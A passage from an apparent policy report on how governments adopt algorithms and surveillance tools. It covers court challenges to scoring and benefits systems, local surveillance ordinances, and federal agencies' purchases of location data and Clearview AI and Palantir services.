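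The judge relied on a 1982 appeal ruling about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. A laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have them retested. He saw the teachers' position as similar and in one respect worse, because people can at least agree on what a drug test detects. He rejected the idea that the Constitution obliged SAS to give up its secrets. When a public body makes such decisions with secret algorithms, he held, the proper remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

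The judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial but dismissed all their other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. The judge accepted that the method might be seriously flawed, but said the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". This left the school district to decide whether test scores are a sensible way to choose which teachers to dismiss.

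The district and the teachers' union settled the case in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The district promised not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. In the national union's announcement, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the local president said this ended the practice altogether, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The secrecy that teachers had objected to thus became a reason for the district not to use the product. However, the district had already dropped its SAS contract in 2016, so the settlement mainly stopped it from resuming the practice.

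### Home care in Arkansas and benefits in Michigan

In 2016 Arkansas began using a formula to set how many hours of home care Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, would pay for. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Now they asked a long list of questions, and software sorted each person into a group with a fixed number of hours. The formula came from interRAI, a non-profit network of researchers, and a software company turned it into code.

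Seven people with severe disabilities sued in state court in January 2017. The Arkansas Supreme Court recorded in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) that their hours of care had fallen by an average of 43%. Some had gone without food or been left in soiled clothes. Unlike in Houston, the main obstacle to transparency was that the state's staff could not explain the software's results. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the litigation had exposed an error in how the software handled cerebral palsy, which had given hundreds of people the wrong allowances.

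A federal judge had already ruled in 2016 that the state's letters did not properly explain the cuts. The department could comply by writing better letters, and it kept using the formula. The state case succeeded because the department had not given the public adequate notice of the new method, which Arkansas's administrative procedure law required. In May 2018 the trial judge barred the state from using the formula until the department adopted it properly. This remedy is close to what Mulligan and Bamberger recommend, and it worked because the judges treated the formula as a rule about who gets care, regardless of how the state had acquired it.

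Michigan's unemployment agency paid several contractors about $47 million for a system called MiDAS. From October 2013, the system compared claimants' reports with those of employers. Employers reported earnings by the quarter, and the software could spread these evenly over the weeks, so that someone who had lost a job mid-quarter appeared to have worked while claiming benefits. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If the person did not answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without human review. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

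The agency reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and concluded that 93% were wrong. A wider review in 2017 found that 85% of 40,195 automatic findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The lower figure suggests that human involvement helped, but 44% is still far too high an error rate for accusations. The agency chose to let the software accuse people without a check, which the purchase itself does not explain, and the heavy penalty came from state law.

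### When governments build their own

A government formula can be secret and unreliable even when no vendor is involved. Idaho's health department developed its own formula for the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. In 2011 many of those budgets fell sharply, and the department at first refused to explain the calculation, calling it a trade secret. The federal judge in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) found the formula so unreliable that it violated due process. The department had built it on a small set of past records after discarding many others as incomplete or wrong.

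Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same mistake as MiDAS on a far larger scale. From 2016 the welfare department took annual income from tax records, averaged it over two-week periods, and demanded repayment from people whose benefit claims did not match the averages. The department designed the scheme itself. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), the judge who approved a class settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation. Elected ministers approved it without that legislation, so their control over the department did not protect the public.

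The Dutch government had a law authorising SyRI, a system that combined records from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Parliament passed the law with little debate, and the authorities used the system mainly in poor neighbourhoods. They kept the risk model secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to it. In 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody outside government could check how SyRI worked. The government did not appeal.

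| System | Who supplied it | What happened | Time from first lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Wisconsin | Northpointe | State kept it, with limits and warnings | Never ended |
| Teacher scores, Houston | SAS | No dismissals on scores that teachers cannot test | 3 years 5 months |
| Home-care formula, Arkansas | interRAI and a software company | Court barred its use | 16 months in state court |
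| MiDAS, Michigan | Several contractors | Agency stopped automatic fraud findings | 4 months; 7 years for compensation |
| Care budgets, Idaho | State health department | Court found it unconstitutional | About 4 years |
| Robodebt, Australia | Federal welfare department | Government gave up income averaging | 9 months |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Central government | Court struck down the law | Just under 2 years |

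These systems all reached a court or caused a scandal, so they are no guide to how often bought or in-house software goes wrong. But they do show that each of the main harms could have happened with software built in-house. Officials who wanted to save money or catch fraud accepted weak evidence and left people to prove the computer wrong, whoever had written the code. If a public body had built the Houston scores itself with the same statistics and targets, good teachers might still have lost their jobs.

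Buying software did make some of these problems harder to discover and fix. Idaho could hand over the formula it was hiding when a judge insisted, but Houston had never had the formula it relied on. Wisconsin couldn't tell its own supreme court exactly how gender affected a score. Contracts can prevent this, and later government-wide purchasing rules try to ensure that they do. A public body that signs a contract without these protections gives up its ability to explain its decisions, as well as any policy choices it leaves to the vendor.

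### What a lawsuit can change

Due process protects a person who is about to lose a job, a benefit or their liberty. A court asks whether that person knew the case against them and had a fair chance to answer it. A public body can often satisfy this test by sending a better letter, holding a hearing or letting the person see the formula, and keep the same policy. In an extreme example from Australia, members of a government tribunal ruled in individual cases from 2017 that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department kept sending out the demands and did not appeal the rulings, although an appeal might have produced a binding precedent. When a woman brought the first federal court case in February 2019, the department wiped her debt. It conceded the point only in November, in a second woman's case.

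Challenges to a system's legal basis had broader effects. The Dutch claimants could challenge SyRI on everyone's behalf because it rested on a public statute. In Texas, separately from the Houston case, four teachers' groups challenged a state rule that required districts to use certain measures of pupil growth. ATPE (2017), one of the groups, announced a settlement that removed the requirement, including the use of value-added scores, from the state's rules. None of its members first had to show that a particular score was wrong. When an agency buys software as an ordinary product, opponents have no statute or rule to challenge, so they usually have to wait until the software harms someone who can find a lawyer.

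Even successful claimants may wait years. Michigan stopped its automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but people whose money it had taken could not claim damages for the violation of their rights until the state supreme court allowed it in 2022, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state then settled for $20 million.

The Arkansas injunction came closest to reopening the policy itself, because the department had to put any replacement through public notice and comment. In 2019 it introduced a new assessment run by another contractor. This time, people who relied on the care could object beforehand, but the ruling did not require the state to restore their old hours.

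## Local laws that require a vote on surveillance technology, 2013 to 2026

A surveillance ordinance is a local law that requires elected officials to approve surveillance technology, and usually a policy for its use, before a department acquires or uses it. Seattle passed one in 2013 after the drone purchase. The ACLU of Georgia counts 26 places with such laws, with a combined population of nearly 18 million. The country has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, according to Crump's *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology* (2021), so the great majority are not covered by such a law.

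### What the ordinances require

The fullest version of these laws is the ACLU's model bill for cities, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024). Under the bill, a department needs a public hearing and a council vote before it applies for a grant, accepts a donation, borrows equipment or signs an agreement to share data. It also needs a vote before it uses an existing system in a new way. These rules apply whether or not the city spends money. Seattle's police would have had to describe the drone before asking for the federal money, and New Orleans could not have accepted Palantir's free software without a vote.

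The department must publish an impact report and a use policy at least 21 days before the hearing. The report describes how the technology works, what it costs, where the department will deploy it and how it might harm civil liberties. The policy states the permitted and forbidden uses, how long the department may keep the data and who else may see them. The council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the proposal protects civil rights.

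Equipment that a department already has must go through the same process. The department has 120 days to request approval, and if the council does not approve the equipment within 180 days of receiving the request, the department must stop using it. Each year the department reports how it used each approved technology, with whom it shared data, what complaints it received and whether anyone broke the policy. The council must then decide whether the technology still passes the original test. If the technology fails, the council must end its use or change the policy.

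The ACLU's proposed bill lets anyone sue over a violation and makes a city that loses pay their legal fees. It keeps illegally gathered data out of court and voids any contract term that conflicts with the ordinance, including a secrecy agreement. Cities have often weakened these clauses or left them out. *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (Fidler, 2020) found that eight of the 14 laws gave residents some right to sue, usually narrower than in the ACLU's bill. Only Oakland, Lawrence in Massachusetts and Yellow Springs in Ohio banned secrecy agreements with vendors. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, by the defence lawyers' association NACDL, found three places whose laws allow courts to exclude evidence.

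Most of the argument over exemptions has been about what counts as surveillance technology, because equipment outside the definition needs no approval. The laws usually make exceptions for emergencies too. According to Cities Today, San Diego lets police deploy an unapproved tool when there is a danger of death, serious injury or significant property damage, as long as they report it.

### From Seattle to San Diego

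Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, passed an ordinance in 2016. Oakland's took longer, partly because residents helped write it. The campaign against the Domain Awareness Center had led the council to create a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission, which began drafting the ordinance with city staff in September 2016. The commission discussed it at six monthly meetings and a public hearing, according to the City of Oakland (2017), and the council passed it in 2018. The council must consider the commission's recommendation before voting on a surveillance purchase, but does not have to follow it.

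San Francisco passed its ordinance in 2019. New York passed one in 2020, but its council could only require the police to disclose the surveillance technology they use. Nearly half of the 18 million people in the ACLU's count probably live in New York, where the law gives the council no vote.

In 2016, San Diego agreed to spend about $30 million on "smart" streetlights, which its sustainability department wanted for data on traffic and parking. Nobody had presented the purchase as a police matter, but some 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. The police took more than a year to realise this and began using the footage in 2018, according to a local newspaper's history in PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). PANA, a refugee support group, belongs to the coalition that campaigned against the cameras. The camera system was switched off in 2020, and the council passed the Transparent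 and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance in August 2022.

### What happened to the requests

Nobody seems to have added up how many requests councils have approved, changed or refused. The ACLU's bill would require each city to publish those numbers every year, which would make the laws much easier to judge.

Fidler's 2020 comparison is still the best. Seven of the 14 places were actively overseeing surveillance, four were not, two had only just passed their laws, and Fidler could not verify what Nashville had done. Santa Clara County, Oakland and the small city of Davis had gone furthest, approving purchases or policies, requiring changes to policies and completing annual reports. The four inactive places tended to be smaller than the active ones, and their police may have had nothing to submit. These counts show whether places followed the procedure, but not whether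 they ended up with different equipment.

The San Francisco Controller's Office's *Surveillance Technology Report* (2025) found that 31 technologies already in use when the 2019 law passed still had no approved policy six years later. The auditors partly blamed the law, because it treats every technology the same, however little it affects privacy. The city may therefore be spending its effort on harmless equipment.

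San Diego had an even larger backlog. The original ordinance gave departments one year to get approval for the surveillance technology they already had, and they identified more than 300 technologies, over 70 of them used by the police. KPBS (2023) reported that none had reached the council when the year was nearly up, so the council voted unanimously to move the deadline to September 2026. By early 2024 only one system, a police network of cameras and licence plate readers, had completed the process, after eight months. In July 2026, nearly four years after the ordinance passed, 24 technologies in about 11 departments were still waiting, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). The board expected to start on them by September, the month of the deadline. It also asked the city attorney to explain how the city decides what counts as surveillance technology.

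Oakland offers better evidence of a purchase that changed during the approval process. In October 2025 the privacy commission voted 4–2 against a $2.25 million deal with Flock Safety, which sells licence plate readers and cameras, because of the risk to privacy. Two members then resigned, complaining that the commission and the council increasingly favoured mass surveillance, Local News Matters reported. The council approved the deal 7–1 in December, but only after significant amendments to the contract, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026). The amendments can't be credited to the commission alone, since the city also faced public protest and a lawsuit over its existing Flock data. But the ordinance ensured that the objections were on record before the vote.

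Advisers can only object to what they have seen. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a paper on public participation in AI governance, describes a lawsuit alleging that Oakland's police and city attorney had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. The Berkeley board received Flock's master contract less than 27 hours before the meeting to review it. The contract gave Flock a permanent licence to use anonymised city data, and let Berkeley leave early only if it could prove a serious breach. The police had mentioned neither term in the reports the city's ordinance requires.

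The Berkeley board also noticed a gap in the procedure. The police had assessed their plate readers, fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones one at a time, although all four would run on a single platform. An officer could identify a car, call up nearby cameras and send a drone after the car, all from the same screen. To the board's knowledge, nobody had assessed the combined system. The board asked the council to delay its vote of 24 March 2026, and the Berkeley City Council's *Annotated Agenda* (2026) shows that the item returned to the council on 7 May.

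### New York's disclosure law

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act requires the police department (NYPD) to publish impact and use policies for its surveillance technologies. The police inspector general, part of the city's Department of Investigation, audits these policies every year.

The department found ways to disclose less than the law's supporters had expected. It covered several technologies with a single policy, which the inspector general criticised in 2022 and again in a later New York City Department of Investigation report. According to City & State (2024), the department also argued that new tools were only "enhancements" of technologies it had already disclosed and so did not need new policies. An audit of its drones found that the published policy did not fully disclose what they could do. The policy omitted mapping technology and a device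 for smashing glass, according to amNewYork.

The audits did lead to some changes. The NYPD accepted 21 of the 24 recommendations the inspector general made in 2024, although not all of them concerned surveillance. The council amended the Act in 2025, and the police revised their policies to comply, according to a note in the NYPD's *Audio-Only Recording Devices, Overt* (2026).

The auditors are also short-staffed. In February 2025 the head of the Department of Investigation testified that the department could not feasibly audit all the NYPD's surveillance technologies every year, so each report covers only some of them. The inspector general left that December. Even with its vacancies filled, the unit would have about one investigator for every 2,400 officers, according to Hoodline (2026). More staff would improve the audits, but this law does not let the inspector general or the council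 refuse a technology, even when an audit finds serious problems.

### Proposition E and San Diego's amendments

In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which reversed part of the city's surveillance ordinance. Previously, the police needed approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, before using a new surveillance technology. They may now use it for a year before submitting a policy. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, they may then continue unless the supervisors pass an ordinance disapproving the policy. Proposition E also exempts the police's public safety cameras from the surveillance ordinance.

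The change in the default matters more than the extra year. Under the 2019 law, the police could not start using a tool until the supervisors approved it, but now they can keep using one unless the supervisors act. The supervisors vote only once the tool is in use, as with any pilot. They have since approved tracking devices for cars in police pursuits, which the police first tried under Proposition E.

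San Francisco police flew drones 1,391 times in January and February 2026, up 673% on the same months of 2025, according to city data cited in San Francisco Bay View's *SF drone surveillance* (2026). The increase can't all be due to Proposition E, because without it the police would probably have sought approval for drones and might well have got it.

Proposition E was itself a democratic decision, and a more direct one than a council vote. A majority of voters preferred to trust the police to act first. But they voted on a procedure, before they could know which tools the police would choose.

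San Diego weakened its ordinance in several steps. Before the final vote in 2022, the council voted 5–4 to cap a successful plaintiff's recoverable legal fees at $15,000 and to exempt city staff on federal task forces, according to the San Diego Reader. When it extended the deadline in 2023, it also narrowed the definition of surveillance technology. In 2024 it exempted security cameras at public facilities and a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can also search, Courthouse News reported.

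Some narrowing was sensible, because the original definition covered even internet search engines. The exemption for the shared database is harder to defend, because a council has good reason to examine a system that lets a federal agency see local records, particularly if the city disagrees with that agency's policies.

### Bans on face recognition

Under a ban, the council cannot approve a technology unless it changes the law. The ACLU's model wording forbids city departments to obtain, keep, access or use face recognition, but allows them to receive results they didn't ask for if the department logs them in its annual report. San Francisco included a ban in its 2019 ordinance. The Oakland City Council's 2021 *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* went further by prohibiting biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

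The bans stopped police departments from openly buying and running their own systems, but some officers got others to do the searches. MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post that police in Austin and San Francisco, which both have bans, had repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run photos of suspects. San Francisco's police made at least five requests, through the police in Daly City and a regional intelligence centre, and none succeeded. Austin's police made 13, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*.

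These are small numbers for big cities, so the bans probably did greatly reduce the use of face recognition. However, the numbers include only requests that left a record. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said that police "are using it but not saying they are using it". The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) had already found loopholes in some of the 17 bans it examined. If a ban forbids police only from owning the software, they can easily avoid it by asking someone else to run a search.

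New Orleans police got around a 2022 ordinance that let them use face recognition only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that for about two years officers had been receiving automatic alerts when cameras run by Project NOLA, a private non-profit, matched the face of someone in the street to a list of wanted suspects. The police superintendent had paused the alerts that April.

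The police had bought nothing, as with Palantir's gift to the same city, so a review triggered by purchases would have missed this. The 2022 ordinance rightly restricted use, but it took journalists to discover what was happening. In such cases a council needs someone who can inspect what officers receive from outside as well as what the department owns.

### The police case

Police departments object that the reviews are slow. Eight months is a long wait for a tool that might help solve shootings, and San Diego's timetable is longer when it includes the time needed to prepare the documents. According to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026), the police write a use policy, present it to residents of every affected district and write an impact report that takes account of their comments. The privacy board then has up to 90 days to review the proposal before a council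 committee and the full council vote.

San Diego's police also argued that federal task forces forbid officers to disclose their methods, so a disclosure requirement would force the city to leave those task forces. San Francisco's police say the new technology works. They told KTVU that crime fell by 25% in 2025 and by a further 20% in the first part of 2026, and gave drones much of the credit.

Many residents agree with them. A follow-up to Fidler's study in Lawfare looked at five cities where proposed ordinances had stalled and found that surveillance cameras dominated the debate in four. About a dozen people came to a 2018 hearing in Hartford, Connecticut, to oppose the ordinance and ask for more police cameras.

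The complaint about cost is the strongest. A process that covers search engines as well as drones wastes staff time, and San Francisco's auditors recommended matching the scrutiny to the risk. The complaint about delay is weaker, because cities caused some of the delay themselves and emergency exceptions cover the most urgent cases. The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) reported that critics faulted the city for leaving a seat on the privacy board empty for a long time and for not producing a definitive list of its technologies.

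The need for secrecy can justify hiding the details of an investigation, but it rarely justifies hiding the existence of a type of equipment. San Francisco's police report their live monitoring of private cameras by census tract, without naming the owners. Their *SFPD Non-City Entity Surveillance Camera Policy Quarterly Report* (2026) lists 11 requests for live monitoring in the first half of 2026, which led to ten arrests. The fall in crime coincided with the new equipment, but crime also fell in many American cities in 2025. Even a tool that clearly works may not justify the loss of privacy, and that judgement belongs to elected officials more than to the police.

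### Which clauses changed outcomes

The annual review had its clearest effect in San Diego, where it gave the council a regular chance to end a programme it had already approved. In December 2025 members backed the police's policies for cameras and plate readers, although most speakers opposed them, and in June 2026 a majority again voted to continue the contract. In November the press reported that the police had used the plate readers to track one of their own officers and a civilian. The council president brought the annual review forward from December, and on 16 November the council voted 7–0 to end the programme. Most officers lost access by noon the next day. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a copy of a KPBS report, adds that the mayor had promised not to use his veto.

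The annual review did not uncover the misuse, and several council members had already turned against the readers because they feared immigration enforcement. But the ordinance meant that a vote on whether to keep the technology at all was already due, and the council didn't have to wait for the contract to expire. A council that angry could probably have found another way to act without the ordinance. Elected executives can intervene too. In Seattle, Mayor Katie Wilson paused the installation of new police cameras in two neighbourhoods in 2026, according to PubliCola.

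Requiring approval before purchase has mostly changed the terms of deals, as in Oakland. It may also deter some deals before they reach a vote. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2019) published documents and said they showed that ordinances had stopped secret agreements between local police and Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. The ACLU campaigns for these laws, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

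The duty to review existing systems has achieved much less where departments face no consequence for missing the deadline. The ACLU's bill would have required departments to stop using unapproved equipment within months. San Diego instead extended its deadline by three years, and San Francisco took six years to review 31 technologies.

Annual reports on their own have changed little. The Oakland police's 2024 report on a database search tool is dated May 2025, but it did not reach the agenda of the city's Privacy Advisory Commission until that November (*Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda Packet*, 2025). By then, ten months after the year it covered, the report could inform the next decision but could do little about how police had used the tool in the meantime.

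The right to sue is harder to assess. It lets residents enforce the other clauses when a council will not, and the Oakland lawsuit over withheld documents shows why they might need it. But such cases are expensive, and San Diego's $15,000 cap on legal fees would discourage most lawyers from taking one.

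## Buying data and search access, 2018 to 2026

Surveillance ordinances apply to city departments, but federal agencies need no comparable vote before they acquire surveillance technology. Some have bought records of where people's phones have been, though they would generally need a warrant to demand such records from a phone company.

The warrant rule comes from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Robbery investigators had used a law that requires less evidence than a warrant to obtain 127 days of records showing which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Supreme Court held that demanding such records is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s that people generally lose their right to privacy in records they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. The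 majority refused to extend it to phone location records, because phones create them automatically and few people can manage without a phone.

Chief Justice John Roberts called the ruling narrow, and it left open whether an agency may buy similar records from a company. Resch writes in *Surveillance for Sale* that, as a result, the question has shifted from whether there is probable cause to whether there is money for the purchase order. No court appears to have squarely decided whether such purchases are constitutional.

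### From a weather app to a federal agency

Location data reaches the government through a chain of companies. Data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, pay app developers to include code that reports the phone's location. They also collect data from the automated auctions that sell advertising space in apps. During an auction, the app sends potential advertisers details of the phone, which may include its coordinates and an advertising ID that identifies the device. Companies that lose the auction can keep the data. According to Resch, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) acknowledged in a document that some of its location data came from these auctions.

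Gravy Analytics, a large broker, sold location data to businesses, while its subsidiary Venntel sold it to government. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had bought $190,000 of Venntel licences in 2018, and that CBP had spent $1.1 million in 2019 on software that included a Venntel subscription. Sums this small are unlikely to attract a legislator's attention. Yet the records the ACLU later obtained from CBP contained hundreds of thousands of location points, a small fraction of what the agency could see.

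The FBI's 2022 contract with another supplier, Babel Street, was worth up to $27 million. The newsletter writer alisav describes it as a deal for Locate X, the company's phone-tracking tool, but Resch says it covered thousands of licences for a platform that searches social media and other open sources. The contract's value is therefore not a reliable measure of what the FBI has spent on location data.

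### The case for buying, and the reply

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress in January 2021 that it did not think Carpenter required a warrant to buy commercial data for intelligence purposes. An advisory panel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2022), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, took no position on whether DIA was right but suggested arguments it could make. DIA could argue that some commercial data, such as topographical maps, affects nobody's privacy, and that other data falls outside Carpenter, so the third-party doctrine still applies. It could also argue that intelligence work counts as a "special need" with different rules, or that the seller shares an interest in the data and can consent to a search, much as one resident of a house can sometimes let the police in.

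The point about maps doesn't help an agency that wants to track phones, and the point about intelligence is of little use to police or immigration officers enforcing the law. Their case depends mainly on the third-party doctrine and the seller's consent.

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) has badly weakened the first of these. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had a warrant ordering Google to supply location data for every phone within 150 metres of the scene around that time. Google produced anonymous records for 19 users, and the police narrowed these down to three people, whom Google then named. The government argued that no search had taken place, because the suspect had let Google store his location and the police saw only two hours of it. Six justices disagreed, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary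 things cell-phone users do". The court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that this reasoning applies even more clearly to data brokers, since people who install a torch or prayer app hardly expect it to sell their location data. They see no reason why paying for the data should change the answer. Laperruque has also compared these purchases to police paying a landlord for a spare key. The comparison is a good answer to the consent argument, because the Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord cannot consent to a search of a tenant's home.

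Unlike a landlord, a data broker can often sell the same data to almost anyone. The Biden administration made this point in 2024 when it opposed a bill to ban government purchases, arguing that foreign adversaries could keep buying data that American agencies could not. Intelligence agencies told the ODNI panel that they would be at a significant disadvantage without commercial data. Some of their uses are fairly harmless, such as studying how people move in response to disasters. Location data can also protect Americans by helping agencies check that a surveillance target is really abroad. But a foreign buyer can't arrest or deport anyone in the United States, and the danger of foreign purchases is a reason to restrict what brokers may sell to anyone.

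The law firm ZwillGen points out that Chatrie did not settle what kind of consent would make location data truly shared. An app that clearly asked users to let it sell their movements to the government would therefore be a harder case. ICE argues instead that the data it buys raises no Fourth Amendment problem because it is linked to advertising IDs, not phone numbers. That is unconvincing, because a phone's location at night usually shows where its owner lives. New York Times journalists needed only minutes to identify people in a supposedly anonymous set of 50 billion location records.

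A court may not test these arguments for years. People rarely learn that an agency bought their data, so few can challenge the purchase, and the Chatrie litigation was still going on seven years after the police obtained the warrant.

### What official reviews found

The ODNI panel reported in January 2022, and the office released a partly declassified version in June 2023 after pressure from Senator Ron Wyden and a records request by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The panel found that agencies were buying large amounts of sensitive information under rules written for newspapers and telephone directories. Their policies treated anything the public could buy as publicly available, even if it showed the movements of millions of people. Agencies also had to use the least intrusive collection method, and the rules generally classed public sources as the least intrusive. In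 effect, this encouraged agencies to buy data in bulk even when a targeted search would have exposed fewer people.

The intelligence agencies could not say how much data they had bought. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, stresses that they did not know what types of data they held or what they were doing with it. Earlier attempts to find out from procurement records had failed. The ODNI panel recommended a catalogue of purchases and uses, regular reviews, and stricter rules for sensitive data, but did not propose a warrant requirement.

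DIA had gone further than that minimum. It received phone location data through another agency, kept records from inside the United States in a separate database, and required approval from its lawyers, compliance staff and senior leaders before anyone searched them. It had granted permission five times in two and a half years. But DIA set these limits itself and could presumably relax them without asking Congress.

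In May 2024, ODNI (2024) announced a common framework with specific requirements for "Sensitive CAI", its term for the commercially available information most likely to threaten privacy or civil liberties. Agencies can still buy this data, but the framework requires them to review their purchases periodically.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), DHS OIG (2023), found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without first obtaining the approved privacy assessments that department policy and Congress, through the E-Government Act of 2002, required. Villegas Bravo (2024), in *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections*, calls the policies they ignored "meager".

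CBP let its contracts expire in the 2023 financial year. The last ended in September 2023, the month the inspector general reported, so the findings may have had little to do with it. CBP said it no longer needed the data and would follow the inspector general's recommendations if it started buying again, according to FedScoop's *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data*. It had promised a privacy assessment of its past use by March 2024, but FedScoop could not find one. ICE sought the missing approvals. In 2025 it bought new tools from Penlink, one of which searches phone location data, 404 Media reported.

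The FBI seems to have changed its practice too. Its director, Christopher Wray, told senators in 2023 that, to his knowledge, the bureau was not then buying location data derived from advertising. In March 2026 his successor, Kash Patel, confirmed under oath that the bureau was buying commercial location data, according to Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance*.

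### Clearview AI and the free trial

Police officers at many agencies started using Clearview AI's search engine for faces before their agencies had decided to buy it. The company built the search engine by copying billions of photographs from social media and other websites. An officer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back similar faces, with links to the pages where they appeared. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in January 2020 that the company's most effective sales technique was giving individual officers free 30-day trials. Officers who liked the product then asked their departments to buy it and recommended it to officers elsewhere.

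BuzzFeed News published data in 2021 showing that people at 1,803 publicly funded agencies had used or tested Clearview before February 2020. Leaders at some of these agencies did not know about it. GAO also found that year that 13 federal agencies did not track which outside face recognition systems their employees used. One agency first told GAO that its staff did not use any such systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

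Purchasing rules hardly apply to a pilot as small as one officer's free trial, because nobody seeks bids, signs a contract or requests funding. A surveillance ordinance that covers any use of a new technology would apply, but it can be enforced only if someone else knows about the officer's account.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police, at first told the country's privacy commissioner that it was not using Clearview. But it had bought two licences in October 2019, and officers had run hundreds of searches through paid and trial accounts. The RCMP later said publicly that it had used the tool mainly to rescue children from sexual abuse. The commissioner found that only about 6% of the searches appeared to be for identifying victims, and that the RCMP could not explain about 85%.

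Canadian privacy commissioners had already concluded that Clearview collected its photographs unlawfully. In June 2021 the federal commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act, because a public body may not collect personal information from a company that obtained it illegally. The RCMP denied that it had a duty to check how its suppliers got their data, but agreed to improve its reviews of new technology. Clearview had left Canada in July 2020, while the investigations were under way.

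The strongest US restrictions on Clearview came from Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a state law on companies' use of biometric data. The ACLU sued Clearview under the act and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals nationwide access to its database of faces. It also bars sales to any public body in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Clearview had to stop giving officers free trials without their employers' knowledge or approval, but a police department can still approve a trial without asking any elected official. Governments outside Illinois can still buy the service, and ICE signed a contract worth about $3.75 million in September 2025.

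### How ICE built its system by contract

ICE has built up its surveillance capability from many separate purchases. Journalists and campaigners have made some of the contracts public.

| Year | Buyer | Supplier | Product | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | ICE | Palantir | Case management for investigators | $41 million |
| 2021 | ICE | LexisNexis | Personal records from many sources | $22.1 million |
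| 2025 | ICE | Palantir | ImmigrationOS | About $30 million |
| 2025 | ICE | Penlink | Social media and phone location | About $2 million |
| 2026 | DHS | Palantir | Analytics across the department | Up to $1 billion |

LexisNexis combines public records with commercial data to show, among other things, where someone probably lives. ICE searched its database more than 1.2 million times in seven months of 2021, according to records that The Intercept published. Palantir's software instead brings together records that ICE already holds or can access, so that an officer can search them in one place. Palantir says that its customers control the data and that it does not collect or sell any itself.

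In April 2025, ICE added ImmigrationOS to an existing Palantir contract without competitive bidding. The system was meant to help officers choose whom to arrest, track people who self-deport, and manage cases from identification to deportation. ICE said that it needed the system urgently and that only Palantir could deliver it in time, partly because the company already knew ICE's systems. This is the lock-in that Cohen and colleagues described. The arrangement was due to run until September 2027.

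404 Media reported in January 2026 on another Palantir tool for ICE, ELITE, which maps possible targets for deportation, with a file on each person and a score for how likely the address is to be correct. Some of the addresses came from the federal health department, which runs the public health insurance programmes. People had given these addresses to get medical care, and no contract with a data broker would have revealed that ICE was using them. ICE can also get information through searches of local police licence plate readers, without buying cameras.

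The following month DHS signed its agreement with Palantir worth up to $1 billion, which alisav says covers AI analytics across the department's agencies. DHS may end up spending far less, but an agreement this large makes it easier for other parts of the department to buy the same software without separate competitions.

Donald Trump campaigned on mass deportation and won, and in July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion, with information technology among the permitted uses. These are fair democratic grounds for defending ICE's data gathering, but voters and legislators had much less say in whether ICE should use health records or commercial location data than in the deportation policy itself.

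### What AI adds to bought data

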